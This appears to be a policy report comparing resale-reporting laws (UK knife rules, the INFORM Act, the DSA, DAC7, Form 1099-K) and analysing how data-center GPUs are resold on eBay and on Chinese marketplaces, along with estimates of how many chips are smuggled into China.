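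The government is mainly concerned about resale. The Home Office's *Delivery of Bladed Articles and Bulk Sales* (2025) explains that some people buy knives in bulk and resell them through social media and acquaintances without checking anyone's age. The police can't easily see those resales, but the reseller's purchase from an online shop leaves a record. The Home Office expects the police to compare reports with other intelligence, such as a buyer's links to a gang or a previous conviction for violence.

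This law addresses private sales indirectly, by requiring a report of the last sale by a more cooperative seller rather than relying on the reseller to report himself. The police then have to work out whether private sales are likely to follow. They learn who may be supplying knives but not who ends up with them.

A UK Parliament document on an earlier draft described the duty as covering "bulk or suspicious purchases". The Act sets only numerical thresholds, so a seller has to count knives but not judge buyers' intentions. This makes the duty easier to follow and enforce than the European one for chemicals, but also easier to avoid. A reseller could order five knives from each of four shops and receive 20 without triggering a report, because each seller counts only its own sales. If all four shops used the same marketplace, its operator could add up the orders, but the Act doesn't require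 it to.

The reporting duty applies to any "person" who sells, including private sellers. Someone who mails six old kitchen knives to a stranger would have to report the sale. The duty would not apply if the seller handed them over in person, or to a social-media reseller who sells to many customers one knife at a time. In December 2025, the Home Office described the bill's duty as covering only deliveries to homes, but the final Act also covers deliveries to other British addresses when one buyer makes the purchases.

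Separate provisions tighten age checks. A remote seller accused of selling a knife to someone under 18 will need to show that he obtained a copy of the buyer's identity document and a photograph, or took other government-approved steps. A courier who delivers the knife to a home will have to hand it to the buyer in person. These rules don't exempt private sellers either.

Under the Act, police forces and the National Crime Agency will be able to order a website to remove unlawful weapons content within 48 hours, and its managers can face fines if they fail to act. Such an order can remove a listing, much as a marketplace's item ban does, but it doesn't require the website to report who bought or sold anything.

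The bulk-sale duty does not seem to be in force yet. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) leaves most starting dates to the government, which must also decide what the reports should contain and when sellers should send them. DWF lists the duty among the measures that need further regulations. The British Retail Consortium's undated notice *New sale of knives rules* gives the date for new knife rules as "probably in April next year", which presumably means April 2027.

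While the bill was in Parliament, the government also consulted on licensing knife sellers and importers, according to Foot Anstey's *UK knife sales regulation*. Under a licensing scheme, legislators would have to decide how much a person can sell before needing a license, as in American gun law.

### The INFORM Consumers Act

The INFORM Consumers Act, a U.S. law in force since June 2023, requires online marketplaces to identify "high-volume" sellers who are independent of the marketplace. Congress passed it mainly to make stolen and counterfeit goods harder to sell online. The law's text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, defines high-volume sellers as those who have made at least 200 separate sales of new or unused consumer products, worth at least $5,000 in total, within any 12-month period in the previous two years.

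Once a seller reaches both thresholds, the marketplace must collect a bank account number, a tax number, a working email address and a phone number, along with the name of an individual seller or an official document for a business. The seller has 10 days to provide this information, and the marketplace has another 10 to verify it. At least once a year, the marketplace must ask the seller to confirm that the details are current. If the seller doesn't cooperate after a warning, the marketplace must suspend the seller's sales.

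Buyers must be able to see the name, address and contact details of any high-volume seller who makes $20,000 or more a year on the site, although a seller who works from home can keep the street address private. Every high-volume seller's listings must include a way to report suspicious activity to the marketplace.

The Act doesn't require marketplaces to report sellers or sales to any authority, and it doesn't require any checks on buyers. It also bars marketplaces from using data they collected solely to comply with the Act for other purposes, unless the law requires it. A marketplace that wanted to compare its sellers with a list of suspected smugglers might therefore need to collect the same details for that purpose too, unless a statute required the comparison.

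The Act requires little of classifieds sites. Some may fit its broad definition of an online marketplace, which covers sites that help people sell consumer products. But the operator only has to count sales for which it processed the payment, so a site that never handles payments would have no high-volume sellers to identify.

On other marketplaces, the law may in practice affect more than high-volume sellers. Michigan State University's *The INFORM Consumers Act as a Brand Protection Tool* points out that a marketplace must either track every seller's total or apply the checks to everyone who sells new goods. A marketplace that finds tracking troublesome may ask occasional sellers for identification even though the law doesn't require it.

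The first enforcement action under the INFORM Consumers Act came in September 2025 against Temu, a large online marketplace. The government alleged that Temu had not given customers an adequate way to report suspicious listings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Temu Settles Product Reporting Method Case for $2 Million* (2025). *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that Temu had allegedly failed to disclose required information about sellers. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced that Temu would pay $2 million and take steps to comply.

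The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Wiley, so Temu paid the equivalent of about 38 violations at the maximum. State attorneys general can seek the same penalties. The case settled, so no court ruled on the government's arguments. Because the Act places its duties directly on the marketplace, the government did not have to claim that Temu was the seller, as it had claimed about eBay in the case over defeat devices.

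### Trader checks under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to marketplaces generally since February 2024. Article 30 covers any trader on a website where consumers can buy from traders, regardless of the number or value of the trader's sales. A trader is a person or company acting for purposes related to a trade, business, craft or profession.

Before a trader can offer anything, the operator must obtain the trader's name, address, phone number, email address, identity document and payment account details, plus any business registration number. The trader must also promise to offer only products that comply with EU law. The operator must make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable and complete, and must show buyers some of it. Most marketplaces with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover of no more than €10 million are exempt.

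Article 30 does not cover private sellers, and the line between a private seller and a trader is unclear, much like the "engaged in the business" test for American gun dealers. Someone who sells a used computer to make space at home is not a trader, but someone who buys used computers every week to resell them almost certainly is. Marketplaces rely heavily on sellers to say which they are, so a trader may claim to be a private individual to avoid the checks.

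The Act also requires a website that hosts users' material to tell the police if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This would cover an offer to sell a gun to a man who says he wants to kill his wife, but usually not a suspected breach of export controls.

Enforcement of the trader checks has been limited so far. In June 2025 the European Commission made commitments by the Chinese-owned marketplace AliExpress legally binding, including some on tracing its traders. As with Temu in the United States, the case concerned whether the marketplace knew and disclosed who its sellers were, not whether it reported individual sales.

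### Tax reports on online sellers

Tax laws cover private sellers better. Since January 2023, an EU directive called DAC7 has required online platforms to report sellers who live or operate in the EU, including individuals as well as businesses. A platform can leave out a seller of goods only if he made fewer than 30 sales and received no more than €2,000 during the calendar year, so a single sale above €2,000 is enough to require a report.

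Under DAC7, a platform must report each seller's name, address, tax number and, for an individual, date of birth by January 31 of the following year. It must also report the number of sales and the amount it paid the seller in each quarter. The tax authority passes the report to the seller's home country if necessary. The report does not describe the goods or name the buyers. A classifieds site that only carries advertisements does not count as a platform, so it does not have to report.

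In the United States, marketplaces and payment companies report sellers' income to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 1099-K. Federal law requires the form only if a seller receives more than $20,000 from more than 200 transactions in a calendar year. In 2021 Congress lowered the threshold to $600 with no minimum number of sales. The IRS repeatedly delayed the change, and in July 2025 Congress restored the old threshold. Some states set lower thresholds for their own tax reports, such as $600 in Massachusetts.

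Form 1099-K doesn't identify the goods or the buyer either. Because the American threshold requires both a minimum amount and a minimum number of sales, it can exempt very large transactions. A dealer could sell 200 eight-GPU servers in a year, containing 1,600 H100s, without reaching the threshold. At $25,000 per chip, the total would be $40 million.

### One used H100 sold for $25,000

Suppose a private individual sells one used H100 for $25,000 through a transaction marketplace. The two American laws apply to sellers in the United States, so for the European laws, assume the seller lives in an EU country and uses a platform there.

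| Law | Who falls within it | Does it cover this sale? |
|---|---|---|
| INFORM Consumers Act | Sellers with at least 200 sales of new or unused consumer products and at least $5,000 in revenue within 12 months | No. The person made one sale, the chip is used, and it is not a consumer product. |
| Digital Services Act, Article 30 | Traders on sites where consumers can buy from traders, with no minimum number of sales | No, unless the person sells chips as part of a business. |
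| DAC7 | Sellers of goods with at least 30 sales or more than €2,000 in a calendar year | Yes. The price is far above €2,000. |
| Form 1099-K | Sellers with more than 200 transactions and more than $20,000 in a calendar year | No. The amount is high enough, but there was only one transaction. |

The INFORM Act would exclude an H100 even if the chip were new. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, defines a consumer product as one people normally use for "personal, family, or household purposes". Nvidia builds the H100 for servers, and an enthusiast running one at home would not change how people normally use that type of product. A new gaming graphics card would qualify, so the Act could cover a busy seller of gaming cards but not of H100s.

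Under the Digital Services Act, whether a marketplace must identify someone selling a chip depends on why the seller owned it. A researcher who no longer needs the chip is a private seller. A small company that sells the same chip after upgrading its computers is probably a trader, at least if the sale relates to its business. The marketplace would have to identify the company before the listing appeared, but would not have to report the sale to an authority.

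Only DAC7 would produce a report to an authority, and that report would be of little help in finding the chip. The tax office would learn that the seller had received the euro equivalent of about $25,000 for one item, but not whether the item was a chip, a used car or a painting. If the sale were in January, the report might not arrive until the end of the following January, by which time the buyer could have shipped the H100 almost anywhere.

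Neither federal law would require a report of the American seller's sale. If Congress had kept the $600 threshold for Form 1099-K, the IRS would have received a form about this sale, with the same gaps as the European report. An investigator could still ask the marketplace for its own records, but would first need a reason to look for this sale.

### Reporting every sale, suspicious sales or only the seller's identity

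A duty to report every sale, like the American one for pill presses, does not require the seller to judge the buyer. If someone buys through a respectable company, the authority still receives a name it can look up when the item later turns up in the wrong place. Violations are also fairly easy to prove, because investigators only need to find a sale with no report. But most reports will concern lawful buyers, and officials have to process them all.

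Requiring reports only of suspicious sales produces fewer reports, and they can arrive in time for the police to act. The EU's 24-hour deadline makes sense for a chemical that someone might soon turn into a bomb. But the authority learns only about buyers who attract attention. Someone who orders ordinary amounts, pays by card and gives a plausible explanation may never be reported. Buyers can also stay below a numerical limit, such as Britain's six-knife threshold.

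Identifying sellers helps an investigator who has already found a listing and needs a name, and it makes it harder for a banned seller to return under a false name. It does not tell an authority that a sale took place. Identification would have been useful against Thomas Caldwell, the unlicensed dealer in the *Bauer* case against Armslist. It would have done less in *Daniel* and *Webber*, where courts had barred the buyers from having guns. Neither the INFORM Act nor Article 30 requires a marketplace to check whether a buyer may have the item.

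The type of duty also affects whether a marketplace keeps allowing an item. A marketplace can avoid reporting pill-press sales by banning the machines, as eBay did. Banning one product would reduce its work much less under the INFORM Act, the Digital Services Act or the tax laws, because these cover sellers of many kinds of goods. Marketplaces therefore have less reason to ban an item and push private sales onto other sites, but the information collected under these laws doesn't show which controlled items people are selling.

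## Data-center GPUs on eBay and other Western resale sites

A private owner in the United States can sell an H100 without any authority learning of it, and people advertise these chips openly. In 2023, when the H100 was new and scarce, Maddison reported in *Top Nvidia graphics cards are on eBay now* that at least eight were listed on eBay for $39,995 to just under $46,000, with some sellers asking as little as $36,000. More recent listings range from single cards to a supercomputer.

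### What sellers have offered

In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions listed a 300-rack cluster on eBay for $59.7 million. It contained 9,600 Nvidia A100s, the model before the H100, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *AI szuperszámítógépet árulnak az eBay-en* (2026). The listing offered free delivery by FedEx Ground and next-day delivery for $50, which suggests that the seller filled in eBay's standard form without much thought about how to ship 300 racks. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* described the hardware as decommissioned.

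The cluster has the computing capacity of about 3,000 H100s, roughly four times the threshold in the November export rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Eleven people were watching the listing, but it doesn't show that the seller found a buyer.

Nobody appears to have systematically counted the data-center GPUs for sale on Western marketplaces. The closest thing to a price survey is *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. eBay blocked the firm's automated requests for records of completed sales, so the firm used asking prices from forums and resellers instead, and it warned against drawing conclusions about the whole market. In *Used GPUs for AI*, Philpot also collected asking prices, but he is the marketing director of Luxor, a vendor with an interest in the trade.

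| Date | Goods | Asking price | Site | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | At least eight H100s | $36,000 to $46,000 each | eBay | Maddison |
| April 2025 | One A100 | $4,500 | ServeTheHome, a forum | IntuitionLabs |
| December 2025 | Three unused H100s | $18,000 each | Reddit | IntuitionLabs |
| Early 2026 | A used board with eight A100s | About $14,500 | eBay | Philpot |
| October 2026 | 9,600 A100s in 300 racks | $59.7 million | eBay | HardverFokusz.hu |

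A used server with eight H100s cost about $150,000 to $180,000 in early 2026, according to Philpot. That is roughly $19,000 to $22,500 per GPU, about half what eBay sellers were asking in 2023.

Some listings don't reliably identify what is for sale. On Tradeloop, a trading site for used computer equipment, one seller offered 2,000 H200 boards at $199,000 each. At eight GPUs per board, that would be 16,000 GPUs worth nearly $400 million. But the description gives an H100 part number and 640 gigabytes of memory, which matches eight H100s, while eight H200s would have about 1,130 gigabytes. The seller may have picked the nearest entry in a catalog, or may have been a broker who had never seen the boards. Anyone counting chips from advertisements would have to decide whether this one is credible enough to include.

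Philpot writes that most of the supply comes from cloud companies replacing older machines, along with businesses that have ended AI projects and some Bitcoin miners. Much of it passes through firms that specialize in testing and reselling retired computer equipment. The buyers include smaller cloud providers, research institutions and companies in regions where new GPUs are hard to get. Those companies may have trouble buying new ones because of high demand or export controls, and a seller can't always tell which.

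The largest listings come from firms that regularly resell servers, which makes those firms traders rather than private sellers. Private sales are easier to find on forums and Reddit, where IntuitionLabs found mostly hobbyists and operators of small clusters selling single cards or small lots. An owner might also sell a whole server privately after an upgrade, like the company in Texas.

More specialized marketplaces are also appearing. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) describes one that opened in July and matches buyers with suppliers. The marketplace had received requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. Because the company also helps with logistics and completing deals, it should know more than a forum would about where hardware is going.

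### eBay's rules on exports

eBay does not appear to ban data-center GPUs. Under eBay's *Military items policy*, as published on its Malaysian site, users may sell goods that the EAR control, though some need an export license for certain destinations. The policy's examples include machine tools, riflescopes, radar and gyroscopes, but not GPUs. Someone with an old server to sell is also unlikely to look for guidance in a policy on military items. The shorter Canadian version of eBay's *Military items policy* leaves out civilian goods with military uses altogether.

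eBay's general rules make the seller responsible for complying with export law. eBay's *International trading policy*, from its Canadian site, requires sellers to make sure that they can lawfully send an item abroad, and mentions that some exports need special licenses. For expensive or highly regulated goods, it advises them to do careful research and hire an expert if necessary. eBay's *Embargoed goods policy* prohibits goods that come from places such as Iran and North Korea, but it does not deal with goods going there.

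The export clause in eBay's user agreement covers eBay's own software, not the goods people sell. According to *Export control compliance obligation*, a record kept by the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, the clause in the September 2026 version applies to "any eBay application or tool". Walmart's terms, which ConductAtlas also quotes, include a notice that goods sold on its sites are subject to US export law, but that law applies with or without the notice.

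It is unclear from these policies whether eBay's filter checks GPU listings that offer foreign delivery. In 2014 eBay only warned people about goods under the EAR and did not block them. It has stricter procedures for some other products. Buyers of certain military items must be US citizens or permanent residents who want the item for personal use and do not intend to export it. eBay told NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, that it uses automated and manual checks to enforce its rules on used airbags, such as the one requiring a vehicle number. It could similarly ask GPU sellers for a serial number.

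Applying the military rule to H100s would stop an eBay seller in Texas from shipping them directly to Malaysia. It would have less effect on an American company that bought an H100 server and exported it afterward. If the company already planned the export, it would have to make a false declaration, but it could also decide to export the server after buying it.

### A used server that goes to Malaysia

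Suppose the Texas company lists its eight-GPU H100 server on eBay in December 2026. The Virginia firm buys it for $160,000 and hires a freight forwarder, a company that arranges international shipping, to send it to Malaysia.

When the Texas company posts the listing, there is no exporter yet. eBay can see the model, the price, the photographs and where the seller will ship. If the seller offers only domestic delivery, nothing in the listing suggests the GPUs will go to Malaysia.

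The purchase doesn't make anyone an exporter either. The Texas company still has no general duty to ask questions, but a request to describe the server as "computer parts" on the invoice would give it good reason to suspect an illegal export. eBay would have the buyer's account and payment details, and it would also have the request if the buyer made it through the site's messages.

The delivery address may reveal more. If the server goes to the Virginia firm's office, eBay's record ends with an ordinary domestic delivery. If it goes straight to the forwarder's warehouse, eBay or the seller could look up the address and see that the occupant ships goods overseas. That would justify a question but little else, because forwarders also store goods and handle domestic freight.

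The Virginia firm becomes the exporter when it sends the server abroad. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States who has the authority to decide on and control the shipment. The firm must classify the server and find out who will receive and use it. It needs a license under the November rule, unless the recipient qualifies for the exemption for US-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster notes that goods already in transit when the rule took effect may qualify for a 30-day exception.

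The government has reason to ask who will use the server, because a server can help Chinese companies without reaching China. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that these companies train AI models in Malaysian data centers.

The Virginia firm could break the law without meaning to. Most export-control violations carry civil penalties even if the person didn't know about the rule, according to Greenberg Traurig. In the worst cases, prosecutors can bring criminal charges, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

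Greenberg Traurig says that forwarders and other intermediaries must also prevent diversion, though carriers try to leave the technical questions to their customers. DHL's *Terms and Conditions of Carriage*, for example, require the shipper to guarantee that it has classified the goods correctly and complied with export controls. A forwarder that relies on such a guarantee may never check that the paperwork matches the machine in the crate.

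The exporter also has to file an electronic declaration with the federal government for a shipment this valuable, so a lawful export leaves an official record even though the domestic sale did not. eBay doesn't see the declaration, and the government usually doesn't see the eBay sale, so nobody routinely compares them. The exporter also decides what to write in the declaration.

But if the eBay buyer is really a Malaysian company using the forwarder's American address, as many foreign shoppers do, the Texas company may count as the exporter. If the foreign buyer has agreed in writing to take responsibility for the license, the buyer's American agent, often the forwarder, becomes the exporter instead. A seller who thinks of the sale as a delivery to a New Jersey warehouse may not realize that any of these rules apply.

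After the server reaches Malaysia, most resales there need a license too. A later buyer can also break the rules by knowingly acquiring a server exported without a required license. eBay would not know about these transfers unless an owner listed the server on the site again.

### eBay's international shipping program

eBay also offers to handle exports itself. The seller sends the item to a domestic hub, and eBay arranges customs and foreign delivery. Under the program's Canadian terms, published by eBay (2025), the seller is the exporter and promises that the item doesn't need an export license for its destination.

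The seller makes that promise, even if they know little about export law, but eBay is better able to check whether it is true. eBay decides which items qualify, determines their export classification and prepares the official filings. It or its contractors may also open the package without notice.

Under the British terms of eBay's *Global Shipping Programme*, the logistics company Pitney Bowes may name itself or one of its contractors, instead of the seller, as the exporter. A company working with a marketplace can evidently act as the exporter when it suits its business.

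The server would not qualify for the Canadian program. According to eBay, the program excludes goods that need an export license and has a limit of C$2,000 for most destinations. Even a single used H100 costs far more than that. The program also does not deliver to Malaysia, and packages can weigh no more than 20 kilograms, while an eight-GPU H100 server typically weighs over 100.

The American program may have different limits. An eBay page for buyers describes shipments from a US hub and lists Afghanistan, which is under a US arms embargo, as an eligible country, so whether an item can go there must depend partly on what it is. An eBay spokesman told Utter in *eBay Clarifies New International Shipping Policy for Sellers* how such decisions were made in an earlier American program. Automated checks ran when a seller listed an item and again when a foreign buyer searched for it, followed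 by a final check at the shipping center.

Checks like these can stop a careless seller from exporting a GPU by accident, but they are easy to avoid. Under the Canadian terms, a sale falls outside the program if the buyer chooses the seller's own international shipping. The Virginia firm would avoid the program by having the server delivered within the United States.

### Marketplace purchases in the smuggling prosecutions

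EconoTimes describes five federal prosecutions over Nvidia equipment, involving 14 defendants, and mentions no purchases through an online marketplace. Its account is brief and doesn't trace where every defendant got the hardware, so some may have bought it that way. But the methods it describes suggest that the smugglers bought in bulk. In the case involving the server maker Super Micro, the company's compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the real machines had gone to China and that inspectors saw nonworking dummies. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that people at a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN.

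In another large case, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Someone who wants hundreds of identical new servers has good reason to use a front company and buy through a manufacturer or distributor, because collecting used ones from strangers would take longer and the machines might not match or work.

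Prosecutions are a biased sample, though, because a manufacturer has compliance staff and detailed order records that help investigators build a case. A person who bought one used server a month on eBay and sent each to a different forwarder would attract less attention. Large lots also occasionally reach eBay. The cluster listed in October 2026 would have supplied about 1,200 servers at eight A100s each, more than half the number in the Super Micro count, but with much older chips.

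### How a GPU listing differs from a gun listing

Some gun sales are illegal because of something already true at the time of sale, such as the court order against Radcliffe Haughton. Almost any American buyer can legally own a data-center GPU, and the offense occurs later, if someone illegally exports it.

Banning GPU listings would mostly block lawful sales. Bans on gun listings have the same drawback, but some prohibited gun buyers use the marketplace themselves. A Chinese company that can't lawfully import an H100 can instead have an American firm with a clean record buy it.

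A marketplace could learn more from the delivery address for an eight-GPU server than from the address for a pistol, because a pistol works anywhere and the server needs a lot of power and cooling. Tradeloop's listing puts the GPU board alone at 5,600 watts, about three times what an ordinary American household circuit can supply. A server delivered to a small office or a storage unit will probably run somewhere else, and the marketplace could ask where. A reseller might honestly answer that it doesn't know yet. The question would also be less useful for a single card, since some versions of the A100 and H100 fit in an ordinary workstation.

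## Data-center GPUs on Chinese marketplaces, and how much smuggling they carry

People in China openly advertise Nvidia GPUs that the United States restricts. Researchers have used the number of sellers to help estimate how many chips smugglers bring into the country. But most of the chips in known cases moved in large corporate orders, and nobody has measured how many sales began with an online listing.

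### A search of Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, searched for the H100 and H200 on three Chinese sites: Baidu Tieba, a forum that people also use as an informal marketplace; JD.com, a large online retailer that also hosts other sellers; and Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. They used an automated search to find possible listings, then checked by hand whether each seller claimed to offer a restricted chip. They found 132 such listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards.

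Nvidia released both models after the US controls began in October 2022, so any on sale in China in 2024 had probably arrived in violation of the controls. An A100 might have entered legally before then. The same search would be harder to interpret today, because some H200s have since reached China legally.

Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated how many chips they had. Their claims averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying these averages to all 57 server listings and 75 card listings gives 98,400 GPUs, which is apparently how Grunewald and Fist arrived at an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

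That total is hard to believe. Their median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in 2024 is about 140,000, so the total would mean that some 70% of a year's smuggled supply was sitting unsold. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and several brokers may advertise the same shipment, or chips that a supplier abroad has offered but not yet sent. The averages also come only from the forum, and a shop on JD or Taobao may hold far fewer chips.

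Grunewald and Fist call the stock figures "patchy and likely unreliable" and warn that some listings are probably fake or offer counterfeits. They also think the search missed the larger sales, because big buyers can get better prices and more reliable delivery from suppliers further up the chain. They treat the listings mainly as evidence that a smuggling trade exists.

The search did not cover Xianyu, Alibaba's site for second-hand goods, where a private owner would be more likely to advertise than on JD. Anyone who really had hundreds of H100s for sale was almost certainly a trader, so the 132 listings are weak evidence about private sales.

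*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing capacity, summarizes two newspaper investigations from earlier in 2024 that counted sellers. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. In August, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

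Grunewald and Fist found about as many vendors as the Journal did, roughly one for every two listings. The two counts probably include some of the same vendors, and a trader with several storefronts could appear more than once.

### Blackwell cards on JD

In May 2026 a store on JD listed three restricted cards from Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after the H100 and H200. TweakTown reported prices of 35,999 yuan for an RTX 5090, a gaming card, and 76,999 and 91,999 yuan for the desktop and server versions of the RTX PRO 6000. The store's name, "AI Hardware JD Self-Operated Zone", made it look like part of JD, and some people took the listings as a sign that the cards were now authorized for sale in China. A user on X cited by TweakTown said the store was a third-party seller with a history of offering unofficial Nvidia products.

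The headline of Zafar's article, *China's Largest Retailer, JD, Is Selling Banned NVIDIA RTX 5090*, calls the cards "definitely smuggled", but the article itself says only that this is likely. Neither account reports that anyone bought a card.

The listings disappeared after people began sharing them on X. The timing suggests that JD, or the store, was responding to the publicity rather than to a routine check. JD also had reason to be careful that month, since the United States had reportedly just cleared it to buy H200s.

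### The customs freeze and rising prices

President Trump approved H200 exports to China in December 2025, but Chinese customs officials soon began holding the chips at the border. Some buyers who needed them urgently turned to resellers. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* cites a price of around $330,000 for an eight-H200 server, about 50% above Nvidia's list price in China.

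Prices for other models rose sharply over the following months. Chip traders gave the figures below to the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports them, except for the B300's starting price, which comes from TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026).

| Hardware | Earlier price | Price by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 server | About 200,000 yuan, late 2025 | Up to 600,000 yuan |
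| DGX B300, Nvidia's flagship server | About 4 million yuan, six months earlier | More than 8 million yuan |
| RTX PRO 6000 card | About 50,000 yuan, start of 2026 | Up to 130,000 yuan |

The JD store's prices for the RTX PRO 6000 in May fit this pattern. They were close to the going rate, whereas a scammer might have offered an implausibly low price.

Smuggled chips have become much more expensive relative to legal ones. In the 2024 cases that Grunewald and Fist collected, the median price was about 1.3 times the manufacturer's, and buyers waited weeks instead of months. By mid-2026, a DGX B300 that cost nearly $400,000 in the United States sold for more than $1.1 million in China, about 2.75 times as much.

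The increase suggests that supply fell short of demand, but the shortage has several possible causes. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro in March, and Taiwan and Malaysia opened investigations. Memory also became more expensive, and Digital Today reports that Chinese AI companies wanted more GPUs. If enforcement did cause much of the shortage, it also increased the potential profit from smuggling a server. A DGX B300 costs about $700,000 more in China than in the United States.

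Higher prices also give people a reason to resell chips that are already in China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* reports that companies began in 2025 to rebuild used A100s and H100s into systems for running AI models, after Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with US rules. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops that salvage parts from broken boards. An H100 that crossed the border only once could therefore appear in several listings over the years.

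The shortage may not last. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 performs about as many calculations per second as an H100, so this stockpile has nearly as much computing capacity as Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in total through 2025. If China let the chips in, resellers would lose many of their customers.

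The American rule that took effect on November 19 may also have brought some hardware onto the market. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers have since offered thousands of B300s meant for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, told CNBC that one seller gave the rule as its reason for selling. The report doesn't identify the buyers, but Chinese buyers have recently been paying far more than American ones.

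### Chinese law and American leverage

Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, according to Epoch AI. GamersNexus similarly writes that what Americans call a black market is "just a market" in China. Chinese websites therefore have little legal reason to remove H100 listings.

Tom's Hardware notes that buying H200s through unofficial channels has become riskier since Beijing's customs freeze. But the freeze applies mainly at the border, and published accounts don't suggest that it requires websites to police advertisements for chips already in China.

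The same sale may need a license under American law as an in-country transfer, but that requirement is hard to enforce. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit the investigations BIS can conduct in China. BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia.

Licenses give the United States some leverage over the sites' owners. BIS could in principle make JD's and Alibaba's clearance to buy H200s depend on how they deal with listings for smuggled chips. A company that badly wanted the hardware might agree, because removing a few hundred listings would be a small concession.

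But this leverage is weak while the customs freeze lasts, because a license is of little use to JD if it can't get the chips. Nvidia's interim chief executive also said in November that the company had stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

BIS could also put a marketplace's owner on the Entity List. That would be a severe penalty for carrying other people's advertisements, and it might not work. BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023, but Inspur's American affiliate, Aivres, could still buy from Nvidia.

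Nvidia told the Financial Times that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products. The lack of support makes them less attractive to companies that need reliable servers, but it matters less to a small buyer who can take a broken card to an independent repair shop.

The Chinese government could get GPU listings removed from Chinese marketplaces far more easily than the US government could. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that in September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies, including Alibaba, to cancel orders for an Nvidia workstation chip. The government wants Chinese companies to buy processors from domestic makers such as Huawei. Smuggled Nvidia chips compete with those processors, so if Taobao ever removes its H100 listings, it may well be to protect Huawei's sales.

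### From counting sellers to estimating smuggling

Grunewald and Fist used the seller counts to estimate how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2024. They first considered smugglers who buy through shell companies and sell through many vendors in China. For this route, they multiplied the number of vendors by the average number of chips each one sells.

They started with 70 vendors and assumed the true number could be half or double that, with a 90% chance it lay between 38 and 150. They assumed each vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or about 200 to 12,000 a year. The low end comes from their average across news reports, and the high end allows for vendors who regularly fill large orders.

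Multiplying a middle value from each range gives a rough total. For ranges this wide, a sensible middle value is the square root of the product of the low and high ends. That gives about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, or roughly 118,000 chips a year. The published median of 140,000 is a little higher. It comes from a simulation that also allows for large orders by cloud companies acting as fronts, and for the possibility that the whole approach is wrong.

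Uncertainty about the number of chips per vendor affects the estimate far more than uncertainty about the number of vendors. The high end of the range for chips per vendor is about 59 times the low end, compared with about four times for the number of vendors. Even an exact count of vendors would therefore leave the estimate almost as uncertain. Sales records would help much more, and the companies that run JD and Taobao should have them for orders paid for on those sites.

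Epoch AI estimated how much AI computing capacity had been smuggled into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median number of actual chips is lower, about 466,000, because many were newer and faster than the H100. If the median is right, smuggled hardware made up roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity.

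The 660,000 figure combines two estimates of the same quantity. One starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI discounts this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales the result up on the assumption that investigators have found only about a quarter of the smuggling.

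With middle values for Epoch AI's main assumptions, the discounts reduce the 282,000 to about 150,000. Dividing that by a quarter, the assumed share of smuggling that investigators found, gives about 600,000. The full simulation produced a median of 530,000. If investigators had found only a tenth, the result would be 1.5 million, so the estimate depends heavily on a detection rate that nobody knows.

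The other estimate starts from the number of sellers. For 2024, Epoch AI used Grunewald and Fist's range of 38 to 150 vendors. For 2025, it widened the range to 20 to 200 because journalists had published fewer counts. It also allowed for much larger sales between April and July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, because the Financial Times had reported that one reseller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of hardware in that period. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

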